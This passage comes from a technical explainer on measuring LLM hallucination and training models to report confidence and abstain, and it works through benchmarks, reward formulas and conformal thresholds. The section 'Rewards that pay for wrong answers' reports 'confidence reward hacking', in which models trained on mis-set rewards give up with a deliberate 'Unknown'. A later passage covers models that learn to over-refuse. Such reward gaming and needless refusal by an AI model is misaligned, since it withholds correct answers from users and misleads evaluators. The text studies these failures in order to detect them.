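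Web search lowered that average from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, reversing the order of the two models. But with search, Opus got slightly worse at programming (25.7% to 29.0%), and GPT-5.2 got slightly worse at law (33.5% to 35.6%). Both companies have since released newer models, so these results are more useful for understanding what search does than for choosing a model today.

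The questions about research papers show best what search fixed and what it left alone. Here the middle column is the total minus the claims whose source was missing or wrongly identified:

| Model | Source missing or misidentified | Real source that doesn't support the claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
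| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search nearly eliminated missing sources for both models, but GPT-5.2 cited real papers for things they don't support almost as often with search as without it. This failure is more dangerous for a reader because the link works and the paper is on the right subject. For example, one claim about SimpleQA cites the right paper but describes the questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

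Fan and colleagues suggest that some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and GPT-5.2 tended to cite research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedic pages.

A claim can fail this test and still be true, as when a model states a correct legal rule but cites the wrong case for it. The 84.0% therefore doesn't mean that 84% of what Opus wrote about research was untrue. The test also misses false statements that have no citation, because the judge only extracts claims that come with one.

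The failure rate also doesn't account for how much a model writes. An answer with 5 claims and a 40% failure rate contains 2 bad claims, while one with 20 claims and a 25% rate contains 5. More reasoning tends to produce longer answers, and its effect on the rate was uneven. On law, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Buyers therefore need to know which setting a published figure refers to.

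Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response also reappeared later in the conversation. The rate rose with each turn in the subjects that required citations but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. Tests that ask only one question cannot detect repeated errors or changes in the rate between turns.

### RadLE 2.0 and scoring by confidence

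RadLE 2.0 tests 16 models on 200 radiology cases and scores them on their confidence as well as on whether the diagnosis is right. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758. These totals don't measure accuracy alone, so 988.7 points doesn't mean the radiologists got half of the cases wrong.

The models rank differently by accuracy than by this score. In an invented example of how this can happen, a model stakes up to 10 points on each diagnosis, gaining them if it is right and losing them if it is wrong. A model that is right on 110 of the 200 cases and always stakes 9 points finishes with 990 − 810 = 180. Another that is right on only 100, but stakes an average of 8 points when it is right and 3 when it is wrong, finishes with 800 − 300 = 500.

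The invented rule rewards exaggeration, though, because a model that thinks it has a 60% chance of being right does best by staking all 10 points. Before relying on any confidence-weighted ranking, a buyer should check that the scoring rule is proper, as the Brier score is.

Even a proper score combines accuracy and the quality of the model's confidence in one number. A hospital that plans to send uncertain scans to a radiologist therefore needs separate figures for accuracy and for discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

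### Why the rates disagree

Here are four published results for GPT-5 models, nearly all of them with reasoning turned on:

| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, no search | Incorrect claims in long answers on well-documented topics | About 1% |
| SimpleQA, with search | Short answers that aren't correct | 5% |
| HalluHard, no search | Claims without a supporting source, and programs with invented parts | 65% |
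| AA-Omniscience v1, no search | Wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct | 81% |

Part of the range comes from the choice of denominator. As a share of all questions, the 81% becomes about 49%. Most of the remaining gap between that and 1% is due to the difficulty of the questions. LongFact concentrates on subjects that the web covers thoroughly, while Artificial Analysis removed easy questions and half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

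Obscure subjects seem to be harder for models than invented ones. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about little-known or fictitious things, including real works by minor artists and works that don't exist. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the work was fictitious. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress a model's default tendency to decline, since the training text contains some mention of minor artists but none of invented ones. A test that uses only invented names will therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

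When a test allows search, a model has to find a source and read it properly, rather than know the answer or admit that it doesn't. An AA-Omniscience score alone isn't enough for choosing a model for a product that includes search, although Jackson and colleagues argue that knowledge still matters there because a model needs some to search well.

Automated judges also make mistakes. Two people checked just over 120 of HalluHard's research claims by hand. The automated judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, a measured failure rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 24%, and a measured 84% to about 95%, so judging errors make good and bad models look more alike than they are. If the judge mostly errs by missing evidence, all the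 measured rates are too high. A sample of about 120 claims from one subject is too small to establish which kind of error is more common.

AA-Omniscience's original grading instructions treat similarly small numerical differences differently. An answer of "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million. Neither counts as wrong, so this affects accuracy more than the count of errors. Artificial Analysis has since switched the grading model from one of Google's to one of OpenAI's, which is another reason to be careful when comparing results over time.

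### What the tests leave out

A lucky answer can get full marks in all three tests. AA-Omniscience asks each question once, in one wording, so it can't show whether the model would still answer correctly if the question were reworded. HalluHard checks whether a source supports a claim, which rules out some lucky claims, but a model can guess a claim and then cite a source that supports it.

Only RadLE scores confidence. In AA-Omniscience, a model either answers or declines, so a hesitant wrong answer counts the same as a confident one. The tests also don't weight errors by the harm they cause, so a wrong software version number counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

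These tests also measure models, while a buyer gets a product with its own prompt, documents and search tool. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction that declining is better than being wrong, and a product without that instruction may guess more. For a product that acts on its answers, the agent tests with repeated runs are more relevant than any of these tests.

A buyer can get the most useful figures by asking the finished product a few hundred real questions and recording the share it answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer. With 300 questions, each share has a standard error of at most 3 percentage points. That is too imprecise to separate two good models, but precise enough to distinguish a product that is wrong on 5% of its users' questions from one that is wrong on 20%.

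## Training models to make fewer errors and to report doubt

Developers can train a model to make fewer errors when conditions change, or to report doubt about the answers it still gets wrong. Each aim needs its own tests, because training that reduces errors can make the model's reports of doubt less reliable.

### Broader and altered training data

Training for longer on the same data does little to improve a model's performance in unfamiliar conditions. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) trained an image model from scratch for 300 passes through the wildlife-camera photographs from WILDS. Accuracy on the training photographs reached 93%. But the model's F1 score, which counts both missed and mistaken identifications, was 29% on new photographs from familiar cameras and about 10% on photographs from new cameras. The score for new cameras stopped rising after about 100 passes.

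*CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on gradual changes such as falling snow, and found that pretraining on a larger collection of labelled images made them more robust. Self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns from images without labels, helped even more when the images and model size were the same. The larger collection may help partly because it contains pictures more like the test images. If so, it gives less protection against changes that the collection doesn't cover, such as those introduced by a scanner built after the images were collected.

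A builder who can't collect broader data can alter the existing examples in ways that leave the right answer the same. If a classifier recognises gulls by the water behind them, the builder can paste gulls onto fields and car parks until water no longer predicts the answer. This only helps with changes the builder thought of, and a change that is safe for one task can alter the right answer in another. Mirroring a photograph of a gull is harmless, but a mirrored chest x-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a rare medical condition.

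Altered data may not be enough on its own. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trained robot-control models built on pretrained vision-language models. One version learned from altered images in the ordinary way, and another learned from the same images with an extra training objective that separates what matters for the task from what varies between scenes. The second did better under all four kinds of visual change. When the camera moved, it completed 68.4% of its tasks, while five earlier models stayed below 11%. However, one of those five did better than the new method with new backgrounds and lighting.

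### Weighting the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can leave a high error rate on a small group. Suppose that 90 of 100 gull photographs show water and 10 show land. A model that gets 98% of the water photographs and 50% of the land photographs right has an average accuracy of about 93%. One that gets 92% and 80% right averages about 91%. Ordinary training therefore favours the first model, even though it gets half of the land photographs wrong.

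Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error of the worst group instead. The program measures the error in each group, gives more weight to groups with larger errors, updates the model using those weights, and repeats. The method can't help much if the worst group's labels are unreliable, which may be why similar training failed on the New York police stop data.

An alternative that takes less compute is to retrain only the model's last layer on a small balanced set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO generally did better than last-layer retraining, probably because it can change the whole model and uses all the training data. On one artificial dataset, the original model misclassified nearly all of the minority examples. Group DRO got about half of them right, but accuracy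 and confidence fell for the majority groups. A confidence threshold for answering that was chosen before Group DRO training may therefore withhold many more answers afterwards.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether the weighting worked. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), it barely differed between settings with very different worst-group accuracy. The choice of groups also affects the results. *Who Needs Labels?* applied Group DRO to images of cells and scored 52.5% with the cell lines as groups, but 42.3% with the laboratory plates as groups in the same setting. Very fine groups contain too few examples, and the weights then reflect differences unrelated to the task.

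The same idea can help language models, with some changes. Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program rewards the right ones, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from that question. In GRPO, a common method, the training loss can then be zero both for a task the model has mastered and for one it always fails, so developers can't use the loss to tell which task needs more weight.

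In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) used the rewards themselves to set each task's weight in training. When they focused only on the worst task, nearly all the weight went to one task until another became the worst, and the model almost stopped practising Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In their final method, the weights also depend on how fast the model is improving at each task. On models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard GRPO and by 6 points over a stronger method, while average accuracy remained competitive.

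*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematical problems by how often the model currently solves them. For Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, its two methods raised pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, by about 10% relative to GRPO. Because one success in eight is enough, this gain isn't evidence that the models became more consistent. Both studies also concern kinds of task that the models practised, so a builder who expects a new kind still has to hold one kind out of training and test on it.

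### Combining models

Models trained for robustness often do slightly worse on familiar data, which makes up most of their input. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tried to avoid this loss by combining a standard model with a robust one. They adjusted each model with a form of temperature scaling until its average confidence on familiar data matched its accuracy. Then they averaged the two models' probabilities and chose the answer with the highest average.

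The adjustment stops an overconfident model from dominating the average. Suppose two models classify a photo of a pigeon on a pier. The standard model relies on the water in the background and gives "gull" 99%, while the robust model gives "pigeon" 70% and "gull" 30%. Their average wrongly favors "gull", at about 65%. If the adjustment lowers the standard model's 99% to 65%, the average favors "pigeon", at about 53%.

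The researchers tested 11 natural shifts, such as new regions and new image styles, and three artificial ones that reversed a shortcut. The last column, calculated from their published averages, counts only the worst group in each dataset.

| Model | Familiar data | Natural shifts | Reversed shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% | about 61% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% | about 83% |
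| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% | about 75% |

The ensemble works when a shortcut disappears. If a gull is in front of a plain wall, the background gives the standard model little information, so its probabilities spread out and the robust model's probabilities determine the ensemble's answer. When the shortcut suggests the wrong answer, as with pigeons over water and gulls in car parks, the standard model is confidently wrong and makes the averaged prediction worse. A developer who expects such a reversal would do better to use the robust model alone.

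The ensemble also doubles the computation because it runs two models. Calibrating confidence on familiar data doesn't make that confidence accurate on other data. The standard model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.6% on familiar data and 11.3% under distribution shift.

*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that methods for coping with new domains were highly effective when models were pretrained on ImageNet, but that today's larger pretrained models already do well on many of the usual tests. The risk now is that they lose this robustness during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task.

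One remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that early work on this improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. Averaging produces a single model, so it adds no computation when the model answers (*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, 2025). *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) randomly resets a large share of the weights to their pretrained values during fine-tuning, and reports results as good as an ensemble's from one training run. So for pretrained image models, the idea behind the 2022 ensemble still seems useful, and it can be applied with less computation.

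The evidence for votes among language models is much weaker. Different models' errors overlap, which limits how much a vote can help. If the errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right 99.6% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models is equally correlated, the error rate can fail to approach zero however many models are added.

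*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of its multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 models, some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

That vote counted the weakest model's answers as much as the best model's, so a smaller group of good models might do better. But *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found no ensemble that significantly beat a single fine-tuned GPT-4o. Comparing the models' vote with the best single model on the same questions would help a builder decide whether several models are worth paying for.

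### Rewarding honest confidence

None of these methods trains a model to report its confidence. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p, whether the model reports 10% or 100% confidence. This reward also gives no incentive to abstain, just like a benchmark that scores only accuracy.

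Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtracted the squared gap between q and the result:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore:

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in brackets is the expected Brier score, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Substituting this gives:

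p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If "Boeing" has a 70% chance of being right and "Airbus" 20%, stating those chances gives a reward of 0.49 for "Boeing" and 0.04 for "Airbus". Claiming 100% confidence in "Boeing" would lower its reward to 0.40.

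Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so doubt was often warranted. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Other sets: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
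|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

The model trained only on correctness appears to have claimed nearly 100% confidence for every answer, since its accuracy and ECE add up to about 100% in both columns. Its ECE on HotpotQA improved only because its accuracy rose closer to that confidence level. The new reward reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

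On mathematics, the new reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate classifier had an equally low ECE and was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but it requires training and running a second large model.

The trained model writes an analysis of its own doubts before it gives its confidence as a number. To test how much this analysis helped, Damani and colleagues told the model to leave it out. ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but the responses were less than half as long. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis, its ECE was still 0.34. The better calibration therefore came mostly from the reward, and a prompt couldn't produce the same result.

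### Learning when to abstain

A model can also learn to decline to answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used a three-way reward with a threshold τ stated in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns 0. At τ = 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above τ, as in the answer rule.

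The study compared three approaches on Qwen3-14B. The first trained the model with the three-way reward. The second left the model unchanged and filtered its answers by P(True), corrected on 500 separate questions. The third trained a selector, a modified copy of the model that judges whether an answer is right, on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. All the training used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. None of the methods trained on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The results below are averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and points are per 100 questions under the three-way reward.

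| Method | TriviaQA: coverage / selective risk / points | NQ-Open: coverage / selective risk / points |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79% / 43% / −14.1 | 57% / 74% / −27.9 |
| Learned abstention, best of four versions | 28% / 22% / 0.9 | 10% / 49% / −2.3 |
| Filter | 20% / 23% / 2.4 | 11% / 64% / −3.1 |
| Selector | 31% / 15% / 4.2 | 10% / 43% / −1.2 |
| Refusing everything | 0% / – / 0 | 0% / – / 0 |

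Training the model to abstain worked far better than a prompt alone. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the three-way reward also beat a correctness-only reward by about 17 points per 100 TriviaQA questions. But it didn't beat the simple filter. The differences between versions of the training reversed from one run to the next, so the study doesn't show which version is best.

The selector clearly did best on TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.85, the filter showed only 2 of 2,000 answers, although at least 900 were correct. The selector showed about 21% of them, and 89% of those were correct. Its three training runs took under 2 hours in total, while the 12 runs of learned abstention took about 24 hours.

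One possible reason for the weak result is that a model that never abstains can't learn that abstaining can earn a higher reward. Suppose it answers a question eight times and two answers are right. Each right answer earns 1 − τ, where τ is the stated threshold, and the other seven answers earn 1/7 − τ on average. The difference is 6/7 because the threshold cancels out, as it always does unless at least one of the eight responses is an abstention. Even after training, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 points in the best version.

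Terven and colleagues used a single model and a small training budget, so a different training setup might work. Automatic marking also rejected some correct answers. After a partial check by hand, the selector's lead on TriviaQA was almost unchanged, and its deficit on NQ-Open shrank to 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A small change to a confidence reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. Suppose a developer doubles the penalty in Damani and colleagues' reward. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct then has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so the model does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong.

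Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and tested whether it occurs. These are the accuracies of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, after training with five of their rewards:

| Reward | When giving up pays | Easy | Medium | Hard |
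|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | p below 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the log score | p below about 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | Unless the model is certain | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up more often on the harder questions. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematical problems but reduced it to almost zero on another, so testing on a single dataset could miss the problem.

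The log score causes trouble because its penalty has no upper limit, but giving it a much smaller weight avoided the collapse in practice. A reward can lower accuracy even if it never favors giving up. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores passed Tan and colleagues' mathematical test but still lowered accuracy on the easier problems in the harder mathematical set from 53% to 33%.

Rewards that encourage honesty can differ in whether they penalize overstated or understated confidence more. The Brier penalty is the same whether confidence is 20 points too high or 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalize one of these errors more than the other, and the trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the direction the theory predicted. A reward that penalizes overstatement more might suit a medical product, where false assurance does more harm than needless doubt. All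 of these experiments used models with a few billion parameters, so the size of the effects in the largest models is uncertain.

### Failures and how to detect them

A model that learns to refuse too much can look safer, because its selective risk falls as it stops answering hard questions. Testers can check for this by collecting questions the model answered correctly before the training and counting how many it now refuses or gets wrong. They should split the results by difficulty, since the losses in Tan and colleagues' experiment were concentrated on hard questions. If the model still answers when pressed, testers can also make it guess after each refusal, as Zong and colleagues did, and count how many guesses are right.

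Doubt learned on one subject may not carry over to another. Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other sets, where it also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. Terven and colleagues' selector ranked NQ-Open answers much better than the original model (an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65), yet at a threshold of 0.85 only 66% of the answers it showed were right. To catch this, the builder has to test on a subject kept out of training and compare the result with refusing every question. If the scores rank answers well but are too high or too low, a few hundred marked answers from the new subject may be enough to correct them.

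Some models learn to hedge without saying anything useful, for example by attaching "about 60% sure" to every answer. AUROC detects this, though ECE may not. Written doubts need a separate test. On mathematics, Damani and colleagues' model often wrote generic doubts that were unconnected to the steps of its solution. A tester can give a second model the written doubts without the answers and ask it which doubts belong to wrong answers. If the second model does no better than chance, the doubts are uninformative.

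Damani and colleagues improved the model's written doubts by first training it on 500 examples with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Anyone who adds such a step should also test accuracy outside the training subject.

Later training can also undo good calibration, even when it has nothing to do with confidence. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, training for correctness alone on HotpotQA raised ECE on the other datasets from 0.40 to 0.46 and lowered AUROC from 0.54 to 0.50. A builder should rerun the confidence tests on the same fixed set of questions after every stage of training, including any fine-tuning by a customer. Platt scaling can repair the ECE afterwards, but not an AUROC of 0.50. To fix the AUROC, the builder needs another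 source of confidence, such as a separate selector, or must retrain the model with a reward for honest confidence.

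## Choosing when the system answers and what happens when it does not

The answer rule sets a confidence threshold by weighing the consequences of a wrong answer against those of not answering, but it depends on accurate confidence scores. It is safer to choose the threshold by measuring how often the system is wrong when its confidence score is above each candidate threshold.

### Setting a threshold from results

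The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect fresh cases like those the system will meet in use, and mark its answers. Cases are fresh only if nobody has used them to train the model, correct its scores or pick the candidate thresholds.
2. Choose a target for selective risk, based on what errors and refusals cost, and an acceptable chance of missing that target, such as 5%.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the answers above it and the errors among them.
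4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on each error rate.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is below the target, after correcting for the number of thresholds tried.

Suppose a builder marks 1,000 answers:

| Threshold | Answers above it | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 5.6% |
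| 0.80 | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 6.6% |

The last column is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate consistent with the number of errors observed. If the true rate above 0.90 were 4.6%, a sample of 500 answers would contain 15 errors or fewer only 5% of the time. The threshold of 0.90 therefore meets a target of 5% but not 4%, even though the observed rate of 3% is below both.

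*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a simpler method, choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed accuracy reaches the target. This leaves no margin for chance variation. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 short requests, each in 51 languages, to three companies' classifiers. For each language, they fitted a threshold to a 5% error rate on half of the requests and applied it to the other half. The error rate on the second half averaged just over 5% but exceeded 5% about half the time.

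Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will look good by chance. The simplest correction for ten thresholds divides the 5% chance of a mistake by ten, so each bound has to hold with 99.5% confidence. For 15 errors in 500 answers, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 5.6%, so the threshold of 0.90 no longer meets the 5% target.

*Learn then Test* (2021) allows any correction that limits the chance of accepting even one bad threshold. A less demanding correction tests the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, each at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first failure. The builder can then accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. In the table, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the builder uses 0.90 and the system answers half of the cases. Starting with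 too strict a threshold can end the search before it reaches a usable one, though. A threshold with only 50 answers above it fails a 5% target even if all 50 are right, because the upper bound on the error rate is still 5.8%.

Whether a threshold passes also depends on the bound used to test it. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes Learn then Test using a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−2m(α − r)²), where m is the number of cases, r is the observed error rate and α is the target. The result must be below 0.05 to pass. With 500 answers, an observed error rate of 3% and a target of 5%, the result is 0.67, so the threshold fails. The exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers gives about 0.02, which passes. Hoeffding's formula also works for partial errors, such as the share of false claims in a biography, but it would need about 3,700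 answers to pass at the same rates.

The number of labels needed depends mostly on how far the true error rate is below the target. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many labelled answers give an 80% chance of meeting a 10% error target. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179. Fifty groups, such as languages, need 450 each, because correcting for fifty tests makes each test stricter. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407, or about 670,000 in all.

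A builder without that many labels can merge groups, but a bound for the merged group may not hold for each group within it. Priye and colleagues also designed a method for choosing which groups to merge. On average it certified 6 percentage points more of the traffic than a method that only balanced group sizes, but its median gain was zero against a version that shuffled the groups first. An alternative they describe, from *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), starts with narrow groups and moves up to a broader one only where the narrow one can't pass.

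### Conformal prediction

A system can also signal uncertainty by returning several possible answers. Split conformal prediction sets how many to return so that the right answer is among them at a chosen rate.

Suppose an insect classifier lists the possible species for each specimen, and its builder accepts that the list will miss the right one 10% of the time. The builder takes 99 labelled specimens that the model didn't train on and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct species. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new specimen, the system scores every species the same way and lists those that score no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, it lists every species with a probability of at least 20%. A specimen with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% then gets one name, and a specimen with 45%, 40% and 15% gets two.

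The cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores because the new specimen brings the total to 100. If the new specimen resembles the other 99, the score of its correct species is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so that score has a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off. In general, with n calibration cases and a miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

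The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, averaged over new cases and over the calibration samples the builder might have drawn. Because this is an average, the true rate for one particular cut-off could easily be 87% or 93% with only 99 calibration cases. The guarantee assumes that new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that any new case could just as well have been in the calibration sample.

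The guarantee applies to the overall rate, not to any subgroup or single answer. If 900 of 1,000 specimens belong to common species and their lists are right 95% of the time, the lists for the 100 rare specimens could be right just 45% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. A builder can get a guarantee for each group by calibrating each one separately, but then every group needs enough calibration cases of its own.

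It is easy to misuse the guarantee by letting the system answer whenever its list has only one name. Suppose half of 1,000 lists have several names and always include the right one, and the other half have one name, which is right 400 times out of 500. The lists contain the right answer in 900 cases, as promised, but 20% of the single answers are wrong. (Papers on conformal prediction call the 90% "coverage", which here means the share of cases the system answers.)

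Guarantees for individual answers exist, but they need much stronger assumptions. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the true rule belongs to a known family of rules. The system keeps every rule in the family that fits its training data and answers only where all of them agree. For example, suppose a disease is present whenever a blood reading is above some unknown level, and the training data has healthy patients up to a reading of 4 and ill ones from 6. All the rules that fit the data agree below 4 and above 6, so the system answers there and abstains in between. Those answers stay correct even if a new clinic sends a different mix of patients. But if the disease sometimes occurs at low readings, the true rule is outside the family and the guarantee fails. Nobody knows the right family for most questions people ask a language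 model.

### What shift does to guarantees

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds and conformal sets after conditions had changed. Its models pick from a fixed list of options, as when routing a customer's message, and give each option a probability. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, three times each on ordinary tasks such as sorting news. They tested every version on nine shifted test sets, which included new subjects, a different mix of correct answers, requests that no option covered, and reworded options. This gave 27 tests per model, with a target error rate of 10%.

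| When the system answers | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage / selective risk / tests over target | Qwen3-4B: coverage / selective risk / tests over target |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability is above a certified threshold | 43.4% / 16.0% / 15 | 55.5% / 7.7% / 5 |
| Learned score passes a certified threshold | 37.9% / 6.4% / 5 | 55.8% / 4.8% / 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 33.3% / 5.2% / 4 | 60.1% / 6.2% / 6 |
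| Conformal set has one option | 53.6% / 24.5% / 14 | 73.8% / 12.1% / 9 |

"Certified" means the threshold passed the Clopper–Pearson test, applied in a fixed order and here with 90% confidence. The learned score comes from a small model that predicts errors from several features, including the gap between the top two options and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues suggest that this score helps because the same cut-off on the highest probability doesn't work for both tasks with 2 options and tasks with 77.

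A rule can meet the risk target on average and still exceed it on some tests. For Qwen3-4B, every certified rule had an average risk below 10%, yet each exceeded the target on at least 3 of the 27 tests. The three versions of each model answered the same questions, so the 27 tests are not independent and small differences between the counts of failed tests mean little. The conformal sets did badly partly because, as in the insect example, their guarantee did not cover the error rate among single answers.

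On some data, no confidence threshold helps. On two of the test sets, banking requests with 77 options and financial tweets with 20, even the 5% of decisions in which Qwen3-0.6B was most confident were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. In a simulation with one version of each model, the models declined all of these inputs when using either the learned score or SHIFT-JEV, which is safe but leaves people to do all the work. General-knowledge questions were more dangerous because, with the learned score, Qwen3-4B answered 66.5% of them and got 16% of those answers wrong.

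A stricter target of 5% made the full method nearly useless. In five of the six training runs, it certified no threshold and declined every input, even ordinary ones. It had no violations only because it hardly answered. The calibration samples had 60 to 350 answered cases, so a threshold could be certified only if its observed error rate was below about 2% to 3%. In one run, the strictest threshold failed and ended the search, although looser ones would have passed.

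The fewest violations came from certifying one threshold on ordinary data and another on data that differs from it, then applying the stricter one to everything. With SHIFT-JEV's score, this rule went over the 10% target in 3 tests for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. Saeed and colleagues found the rule only after looking at the results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

### Withholding an unreliable probability

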